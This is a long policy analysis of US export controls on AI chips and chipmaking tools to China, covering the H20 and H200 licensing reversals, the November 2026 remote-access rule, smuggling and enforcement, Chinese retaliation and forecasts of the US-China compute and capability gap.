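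The most important threshold is a total processing performance score of 4,800. According to ArentFox Schiff, the worldwide licence requirement does not cover a chip below that score unless its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, scored about 5,300. After BIS tightened the rules in 2023, Nvidia made a version for China that scored about 4,700.

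The rules also set a threshold for the performance density of data-centre chips, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without this threshold, a company could replace one large controlled chip with several small uncontrolled ones.

### Tools and memory

Controls on finished chips limit how much computing power China can buy, and controls on chipmaking tools limit how much it can make. A smuggled lithography machine can add far more to China's supply than a smuggled H200 chip, because it can print chips for years. Tool controls take longer to work because factories keep the machines they already own. To shorten that delay, the United States restricts spare parts and bars Americans from servicing advanced Chinese factories.

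TPP measures a chip's processing performance, so it can't be applied to the machines that make chips. BIS instead lists these tools by their technical features, and separately controls American goods that the seller knows will go to a factory making advanced chips. A tool that can be sold without a licence to a factory making simple car chips may therefore need one if it is going to a factory making AI chips. The United States also depends more on its allies to control tools than to control chips, since ASML is Dutch and several other leading toolmakers are Japanese. The Netherlands and Japan each have their own export controls.

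The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought high-bandwidth memory (HBM) under export control. It restricts memory according to how much data it moves per second for each square millimetre. This test applies to separate stacks of memory, but once a manufacturer attaches them to a processor, BIS judges the whole package as a processor. For several months Nvidia could therefore sell China the H20 with its HBM attached, while Samsung could not sell Huawei the same kind of memory on its own.

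### From 2022 to the H20 reversals

Each of the first two rounds of chip controls led Nvidia to design a product just inside the new limits.

| Date | What BIS did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controlled chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips, and the tools to make advanced chips | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links |
| October 2023 | Dropped the link-speed test and added performance density | Nvidia designed the H20 |
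| December 2024 | Controlled HBM and more tools, and blacklisted 140 companies | China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States the next day |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule | The Trump administration abandoned it in May |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easy access for close allies and limits on quantity for most other countries. It also covered the weights of some closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally repeal it until November 2026. For those 18 months, exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

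American policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025. In April the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the American government 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks, and Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

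### The H200 rule of January 2026

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It moved chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP figures below are calculated from the makers' specifications.

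| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 GB/s | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | Presumed denial |
| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 8,000 GB/s | Presumed denial |

To qualify for the easier review, the seller must certify several things:

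- The sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity needed for American customers.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users off the chips.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before they leave. It may test a sample from each batch.

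If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, the cap would allow 500,000 for China, or a third of the two countries' combined total. The cap applies to each product separately, and American buyers have largely moved on to newer chips, so the number of H200s Nvidia may sell to China will grow slowly.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still face a presumption of denial, and so do shipments straight from Taiwan to China. H200s therefore have to pass through the United States on their way from TSMC to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this route lets the government collect its 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the country.

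### What BIS approved and what arrived

Chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,000, about a quarter. These figures come from licence records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

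If all the approved chips were H200s, they would supply about as much processing power as all the AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

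Beijing was partly responsible for the slow start. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told their agents not to let H200s in. Two weeks later it reported that the government had approved a first batch for a few large internet companies. The two reports are consistent with a policy of importing enough chips to keep the best laboratories working while leaving most of the market to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

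The committee stressed that the Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. Both deny working for the military, and the listing does not in itself bar a company from buying American chips. The committee's more serious complaint is that Nvidia asked to sell chips through companies that may have been fronts for smugglers.

### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could usually rent one abroad. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing time was not an export, because no controlled item changed hands. The law firm Wiley describes these opinions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and says the new rule narrows but does not completely overturn them.

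The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with head offices in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It defines significant as more than 12 million TPP in total:

- H100s: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips
- B300s: 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 220 chips

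This leaves room for small customers but not for frontier training. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need about a year to repeat DeepSeek V4 Pro's main training run.

Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among connected sites. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit also applies to "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If Alibaba rented 500 H100s in each of two separate Malaysian data centres, each site would provide 7.9 million TPP and stay below the limit, but if the two were linked, they would count as one site with 15.8 million.

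The rule also covers later changes of use. An operator that bought chips to serve Malaysian banks would need a licence before transferring enough of them to ByteDance's work. The rule still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server. Export law often exempts foreign products that contain small amounts of American content, but this rule does not.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions", a threat limited to their future supply of chips. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. The opinions of 2009 and 2014 give operators a strong defence for what they did before the rule.

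Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). TikTok can therefore keep using rented chips to choose videos for its users in South-east Asia. This exemption will be hard to enforce because the same chips can also train language models, and an inspector would need to see what software they were running.

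A separate part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. American companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes the result as a two-tier market. Amazon can equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a local competitor has to apply for one and wait.

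Critics say the rule controls the wrong thing. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune opinion article, compares it to a law that licenses the sale of printing presses but not their use. The comparison is fair for an operator that already has all the chips it needs, though the provision on changes of use covers part of this gap. The Remote Access Security Act would close the rest by letting BIS license remote access. The House passed it by 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not.

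Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This matters to exporters because BIS now has to interpret and enforce a text it did not draft.

### Where the rules leak

Most smuggled chips are first sold legally. A company in a country where their sale is allowed orders them, usually already inside servers, and they later pass through other companies to China. American law punishes a seller that knew where the chips were going or deliberately avoided finding out, but each extra company in the chain makes that harder to prove.

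Licensing can fail too. According to the Fortune article, *The New York Times* found that BIS had approved H200 sales to New Matrix, a Chinese company whose registered address was empty and which had ties to a private equity fund under sanctions. Case-by-case review depends on investigating each case, and BIS has few investigators abroad. CNAS reported in 2025 that one BIS officer covered all of South-east Asia and Australasia.

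A third leak was in chip manufacturing. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. Another Chinese chip designer, Sophgo, had ordered matching dies. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Chip factories and packaging companies must now assume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. This puts the burden on TSMC, which can see what it is making, rather than on an official who would have to find out later. The November 2026 rule leaves factories fewer ways to overcome the assumption when the designer is not on an approved list.

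### Megaspeed and the enforcement record

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers, is the most prominent case still open. It helped generate at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments, according to the Fortune article. The US Justice Department is criminally investigating whether any of those chips ended up in China, and Singapore is also investigating. Megaspeed's rentals were probably legal at the time, so the criminal case depends on whether chips physically entered China.

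Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in early December that the company had broken no trade laws. He could be right even if investigators conclude that Megaspeed diverted chips, because Nvidia would be liable only if it knew or chose not to know. According to the Fortune article, $10 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips are now with Chinese competitors and the Chinese military. That figure would be strong evidence of how well the controls work, but it would do little to identify who broke them.

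The cases American prosecutors have won are small compared with the smuggling that Epoch AI and others estimate. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At about $30,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, less than 1% of what Epoch estimates had been smuggled by the end of 2025.

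Penalties for toolmakers and software companies have been larger but slow. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay more than $140 million over sales that began a decade earlier to a Chinese military university. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over equipment that reached SMIC through South Korea, mostly in 2021 and 2022. Such a late fine may deter other sellers, but SMIC had already had the use of most of the equipment for about four years.

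Enforcement abroad depends on governments whose companies profit from the trade. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025. Singapore charged three men with fraud that year over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and its investigation extends to servers from the American company Super Micro. But according to Garekar, Singapore's home affairs ministry complains that American investigators did little to help despite repeated requests. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licence requirements. This threat may make their governments more vigilant, or less willing to share what they find.

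### China's countermeasures

China called the remote-access rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and warned that it might retaliate, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Its strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets for electric motors, weapons and chipmaking machines. China had 91% of the world's rare-earth refining capacity in 2024, according to S&P Global figures in EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

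In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. In October it added five more and announced a rule modelled on the American one. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Beijing would have decided case by case whether to license materials for making advanced chips. ASML could have needed China's permission to ship a machine from the Netherlands to Taiwan, much as TSMC needs American permission to ship a chip from Taiwan to Shanghai.

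China suspended the October measures a few weeks later as part of a trade truce, and has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The April controls remain in force. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that rare-earth shipments are still far below pre-dispute levels. A licensing system lets Beijing slow deliveries without announcing a ban, which makes it harder for Washington to show that China has broken the truce.

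China has also acted against individual American companies. It barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products in 2023, and in 2025 its competition regulator said a preliminary investigation had found that Nvidia broke antitrust law. These measures also hurt China, because they discourage purchases of parts that its own companies still want. Rare-earth controls have a different drawback, because the more China uses them, the more other countries will pay to build their own refineries.

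### The November meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. They agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi also called for the two countries to work together on AI safety, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China's official account does not mention chip controls or rare earths, and neither side announced an agreement on them.

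Analysts disagree about who gained. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group told Reuters that China had won more strategic space, including an easing of the technology embargo, while the United States had gained nothing. His view fits the H200 policy better than it fits November, when the controls were tightened. Rogers Pay of the consultancy Trivium China thought that simply keeping the truce was significant, given the pressure on Trump at home.

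The earlier meetings of 2026 produced a Board of Trade, a plan for each side to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, and a promise of better communication about AI risks (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Chips are harder to negotiate over because both governments treat them as a security matter. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they may extend the truce. If it lapses on 10 January, China could bring back its October controls five weeks before data centres abroad need licences for their Chinese customers.

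## Whether export controls will preserve the American lead

Export controls have kept China short of AI chips, but American models are still only months ahead. Supporters blame leaks in the controls and expect the lead to grow as the government closes them. Opponents think the controls are building up the Chinese rivals that will eventually end the American lead.

The case for controls needs four claims to hold:

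1. Frontier models depend on compute.
2. China cannot soon make enough chips for itself.
3. The United States can enforce its rules.
4. A lead of months is worth having.

### Frontier models depend on compute

The compute used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire. OpenAI needed around 25,000 processors to train GPT-4, and a single frontier model could take millions by 2030, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek named compute as its biggest constraint. In November 2026, Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud growth would not return to its previous pace until 2028 (EconoTimes, *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, 2026). These admissions are credible because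 investors dislike them, although American rules also give companies a convenient excuse for late products.

The best objection to the view that export controls will preserve the American lead is that Chinese laboratories have stayed close with far fewer chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. A Brookings article quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argued that controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to get more out of each chip.

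In *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for tighter controls, Anthropic replies that better methods multiply compute but do not replace it. Laboratories also need compute to run the experiments that produce those methods. This explains why chips still matter, but not why the lag has been so short. One reason is that Chinese companies had more compute than the controls were meant to allow. Counting rented and smuggled chips, they could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a fifth of the roughly 14 million in the United States.

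### China cannot soon make enough chips

At the end of 2025 Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's. McGuire expects that ratio to reach 17 in the second half of 2027. He calculates that even if Huawei made 100 times as many chips by then, it would produce less than half of Nvidia's total computing power.

China has exceeded expectations under export controls before. In September 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor made by SMIC that was well beyond what American rules were supposed to let Chinese factories produce. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls it the most dramatic example of a general tendency to underestimate Chinese workarounds.

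A phone needs one small processor, while a frontier model needs tens of thousands of large ones with fast memory attached. Matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). The larger cluster would use more energy, and dividing the work among its chips would be harder.

Chinese analysts partly agree that China cannot make enough chips. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang says the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck. Another analyst, Chen Jing, says Chinese chips can already handle many inference tasks. The claim is therefore strong for frontier training, at least until 2028, but weaker for running existing models.

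### The United States can enforce its rules

The best evidence that enforcement can work comes from the weeks after the remote-access rule of November 2026. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times, and Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. ByteDance's planned 300-megawatt data centre in Brazil faced financing delays, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження США на чипи Nvidia збільшать відставання Китаю у сфері ШІ* (2026). The 7% price fall could have other causes, but together these reports suggest that the rule reduced demand.

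Export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), which recommends investing in innovation instead. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Nvidia's chief executive said in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling." CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reported that two days earlier he had spent nearly 12 hours before a House committee, largely answering that he did not know or recall.

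Supporters answer that controls only have to slow China down, and that Congress now wants them enforced. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, both attack sales that put American security at risk. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, has said Washington will tighten the rules if it confirms that the most advanced chips reached China.

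Washington's own decisions may weaken export controls more than smuggling does. BIS approved the sale of 879,000 chips to China in six months, more than the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. Few of the approved chips had arrived by July. Nvidia's shipments of H200-generation chips have since halted, according to Tao, but a future administration could easily restart them.

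### A lead of months is worth having

A short lead is most clearly valuable in cybersecurity. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and says the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built a model this capable first, the Chinese government could have used it to search for the same flaws before anyone repaired them.

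A larger argument is that AI could speed up AI research and turn a lead of months into one of years. The laboratory with the best model can use it to write code, run experiments and build a better successor, which speeds up the next round. Anthropic expects compute to strengthen this loop, because a laboratory with more chips can run more automated researchers and test more of their ideas.

But faster research does not by itself lengthen a lead. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model sixfold a year, a follower with one fifth of the leader's compute trails by 10.8 months. If AI makes research twice as fast, the compute needed falls 36-fold a year (6 × 6), and the lag depends on whether the follower also gets the new methods.

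| Who benefits from the faster research | Follower's lag |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.8 months |
| Leader and follower | 5.4 months |
| Only the leader, for one year | 22.8 months |

If the methods spread, the follower reaches the leader's current level in half the time (ln 5 / ln 36 ≈ 0.45 years), but the leader also advances twice as fast, so the gap in capability stays the same. If the leader keeps the methods secret, it does two years' research in one, and the follower falls another 12 months behind.

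The feedback argument therefore depends on secrecy as much as on speed, and secrecy has been poor. Chinese laboratories read American papers, hire people who have worked in American laboratories and, according to Anthropic, use Claude for research. They also make discoveries of their own. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that distillation can improve a model only so far and does not fully explain Chinese progress. The lag, measured in months, has so far shown no clear sign of growing. Feedback could still lengthen it if American companies stop publishing, guard their models better and use their most capable systems only in-house.

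RAND gives a different reason why compute matters, which holds even if followers catch up. If both countries have equally good models, a country with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many AI workers. So even when the gap in capability is small, one country's economy or army could get much more out of AI than the other's.

Anthropic also argues that a comfortable lead would let laboratories test their models more carefully. That assumes they would use the extra time for testing. American laboratories would still face pressure from one another, even if their Chinese rivals were two years behind.

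### The case against controls

Nvidia mainly argues that export controls give Huawei a protected market. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, defends licensed sales as a way to keep American influence in China, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the machines to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Both companies would benefit commercially from the policies they favor, Nvidia by selling more chips and Anthropic by facing weaker competitors.

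When Nvidia cannot sell, some of its customers' money goes to Chinese suppliers. A telecoms analyst, Ma Jihua, told the Global Times that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips. But Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. It lacks memory and advanced manufacturing, and sales of Nvidia chips would not affect its access to either. Beijing has also protected Huawei by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips, and it set up the Big Fund eight years before the 2022 controls. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's push for self-sufficiency.

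Huang's argument is stronger over the long term. The shortage has let Huawei raise its prices, which gives it more to spend on research. If China solves its memory problem around 2030, Huawei will have spent years serving customers who might otherwise have stayed with Nvidia.

Opponents also say that controls cost American companies the revenue that pays for research. Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. The technology-policy think tank ITIF (2025) modelled a complete loss of the Chinese market and concluded that lower revenue could reduce American chipmakers' research and employment. However, a CSIS study of 30 firms found no harm to innovation. Nvidia can also sell nearly everything it makes elsewhere, so it is less exposed than companies with fewer alternative customers. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* reports that American firms that lost Chinese customers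 were generally not finding new ones.

A third complaint is that export controls push developers away from Nvidia's software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and a laboratory with years of CUDA code has a strong reason to keep buying Nvidia chips. But a company that cannot get those chips has to adapt its code to run on other chips. The open-source project vLLM Ascend, which helps models run on Huawei's chips, already lists support for DeepSeek V4 Pro on several Ascend systems, Tao reports. Chinese developers are also designing models for chips from Huawei and Alibaba, according to InternetUA.

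This matters most if the new software spreads abroad. A Brazilian company that downloads a Chinese model tuned for Ascend chips might decide to buy the chips too. For now Huawei can hardly meet demand at home, so it has few chips to export. Selling H200s to China might keep some developers on CUDA, but Beijing has told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips whatever Washington allows.

Chinese officials object on different grounds. The commerce ministry said on 17 November that the remote-access rule interfered with normal trade and disrupted global supply chains. This complaint of harm fits poorly with the claim in Chinese state media that controls only speed up self-reliance. Anthropic suspects that officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence American policy.

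### What studies have measured

Most studies of export controls use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares companies affected by the rules with similar companies that were not. If both groups were growing at the same rate beforehand, a difference in growth afterwards is evidence that the rules had an effect.

*The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) examined companies on China's mainland stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. Companies that Washington put on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, went on to spend more on research and file more patents. The effect was concentrated among firms with stiffer competition and higher costs. A study of controls on dual-use technology from 2007 to 2019, cited by the Washington think tank CEPA, also found "more high-quality innovations" among Chinese manufacturers.

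These results only weakly support the claim that pressure encourages Chinese innovation. Washington blacklists companies because they are strategically important, which also gives Beijing reason to help them, and that help may explain some of the results. Nor do more patents mean that a company can build a working chip factory. Sanctions have also reduced the number and quality of some Chinese firms' patents by cutting the firms off from American inventors.

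*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared patent filings in restricted and unrestricted fields to measure the flow of knowledge. In the restricted fields, American filings in China fell by 12% to 40%, while filings by Chinese applicants did not fall significantly. The controls therefore reduced American patenting in China without clearly reducing Chinese invention.

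The best-known evidence on American suppliers comes from economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Liberty Street Economics (2024), the bank's research blog, reports that affected suppliers' shares lost 2.5% more than general market movements would explain over the 20 days after news of a control. The losses totaled $130 billion, or $857 million for the average supplier. The full study, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, also found lower profits and employment, and no sign that suppliers replaced their Chinese customers with others at home or in friendly countries.

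The $130 billion measures what investors expected to lose, not sales that companies lost. Investment by the affected suppliers did not fall significantly, which suggests they still saw good long-term prospects. The study's findings about China are more awkward for supporters of controls. Targeted Chinese firms quickly found domestic suppliers and bought more from companies in countries allied to the United States, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A control that only one country applies can therefore move sales to that country's allies.

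Evidence on Chinese chip output comes from estimates rather than controlled comparisons. McGuire reports that SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei could obtain 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's 910C chip uses two dies, so 1.5 million would have been enough for 750,000 chips. On those figures, the memory shortage cut output by 60% to 73%.

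*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) reports other estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, with SemiAnalysis putting it at about 800,000 chips and the Trump administration at 200,000. The higher number may be what Huawei could have made with enough memory. China's large stockpile of foreign memory may also have eased the shortage in 2025, in which case the shortage's full effect would only be showing up now.

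### Why the effect is hard to isolate

The United States has not applied its export controls consistently, so nobody has seen what they would do if it did. Nvidia sold China the H800 for a year after the first rules. According to McGuire, nearly three million Ascend dies that TSMC made in 2023 and 2024 ended up with Huawei. Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on chips it had imported before the rules tightened in 2023. Washington then blocked sales of the H20, allowed them, and allowed sales of the H200, while Beijing discouraged companies from buying either chip.

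A small gap between American and Chinese models could mean that export controls do little even when enforced, or that they have never been tight enough to have their full effect. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes China's progress largely to loopholes and distillation. That could be true, but it would also let a supporter treat a wide gap as proof that controls work and a narrow one as proof that they need tightening.

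The tighter export controls of November 2026 are a better test of whether such controls preserve the American lead. However, the new safeguards against distillation and the jump in frontier capabilities with Fable 5.2 could also widen the gap in 2027.

### The compute ratio in 2028

A rough calculation shows how much difference enforcement could make. It compares the compute in the United States at the end of 2028 with the compute that Chinese companies could use, and starts from the estimates for the end of 2025. It assumes that:

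- Nvidia's output doubles each year from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which adds 161 million to the 20 million already sold. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 and 2028.
- The United States keeps 72% of the total, or about 130 million.
- Huawei makes 900,000 H100-equivalents a year.
- Under loose controls, China imports the 7.5 million H200s in McGuire's two-year export scenario, and smuggling and renting keep their present shares of the market.
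- Under tight controls, imports, smuggling and renting all stop.

| Millions of H100-equivalents, end of 2028 | Loose controls | Tight controls |
|---|---|---|
| Already in China at the end of 2025 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Made by Huawei, 2026–2028 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Imported under licence | 7.5 | 0 |
| Smuggled | 3.6 | 0 |
| Rented abroad | 9.3 | 0 |
| Chinese total | 24.9 | 4.5 |
| American total | 130 | 130 |
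| Ratio | 5 to 1 | 29 to 1 |

Loose controls would leave the ratio of American to Chinese compute about where it was at the end of 2025, while perfect enforcement would multiply it by nearly six. Renting is China's largest single source of compute, so ending it alone would raise the ratio from 5 to 8. If Huawei tripled its output under tight controls, the United States would still have 13 times as much compute as China. The calculation leaves out Google's chips, which would raise the American total, and smaller Chinese chipmakers, which would raise the Chinese total.

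The formula gives a lag of 10.8 months at a ratio of 5 to 1 and about 23 months at 29 to 1, the ratio under tight controls. But the lag measured in 2026 was three to eight months, so the formula overstates it. If it overstates the lag under tight controls by the same proportion, that lag would be 6 to 17 months.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) suggests that even if export controls work, slow permits and grid connections could reduce the American total by pushing chips to other countries. The paper models the returns on a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, not including China. A one-year delay reduced the $10 billion lifetime value of an American site by about $550 million and moved the United States from second place to fifth. The model does not forecast the balance with China.

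How officials count compute would also affect policy. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the current ratio of American to Chinese compute at between 9 and 12 to 1, and suggest limiting exports so that it stays around 8 or 9. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would allow sales only while the ratio is at least 10 to 1. At the end of 2025 it was about 11 to 1 if China's total excludes rented and smuggled chips, and 5 to 1 if it includes them. Moolenaar's rule could permit or forbid the same sale depending on whether officials count those chips.

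### What forecasters expect

| Forecast | Date | Expected balance | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* | 2025 | China trails by 3–6 months through 2028 | The United States keeps its lead in compute, and China steals some secrets and models |
| Anthropic, first scenario | May 2026 | The United States leads by 12–24 months in 2028 | Washington closes loopholes and stops distillation |
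| Anthropic, second scenario | May 2026 | China trails by only a few months in 2028 | Washington fails to act or loosens controls |
| Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* | November 2026 | China could trail by up to nine months | Chip controls and distillation safeguards both slow Chinese laboratories |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, reported by InternetUA | December 2026 | The gap widens in 2027 | Chinese companies lose rented chips while American ones keep buying |

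Anthropic's two scenarios leave out the important possibility that Washington tightens controls and China stays close anyway through efficiency or shared methods. The company has an interest in the outcome because it competes with the Chinese laboratories and accuses them of copying Claude. Phillips-Robins, who wants limited exports, advised the commerce secretary while the Biden administration was tightening the rules.

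A nine-month lead would be only slightly longer than the top of the range measured in 2026, and it falls within the estimated 6 to 17 months under tight controls. A lead of 12 to 24 months, Anthropic's figure, would require nearly perfect enforcement or research gains that American laboratories keep to themselves.

Bloomberg Intelligence expects the Chinese AI industry to lose money until at least 2030 because of price wars and heavy spending on equipment. These losses could make laboratories more dependent on state subsidies and delay stock-market listings by DeepSeek and Moonshot.

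Chinese forecasts are more optimistic about China's use of AI than about its position at the frontier. Xiang thinks the gap between the best models "could persist for quite some time", but that China can match or beat the United States in making AI affordable. Alibaba expects chips from its design unit, T-Head, to fill part of its shortage. Li Cheng, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, thinks China's energy supply and industrial uses of AI could erode the American advantage (Chow, 2026, *US AI lead vulnerable to China amid 'structural challenges'*). These forecasts are compatible with the American ones, because a country can fall further behind at the frontier while making more use of the models it already has.

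### How earlier forecasts did

Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reports that some experts thought American technology was at least three years ahead when the first controls appeared in October 2022. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a CSIS analysis published at the time, called the new rules "a genuine landmark". Within about two years, the American lead had shrunk to months.

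Forecasts of a shrinking American lead have been no more accurate. In July 2026, Chow reported in an Alibaba-owned newspaper that the lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record, a month before Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

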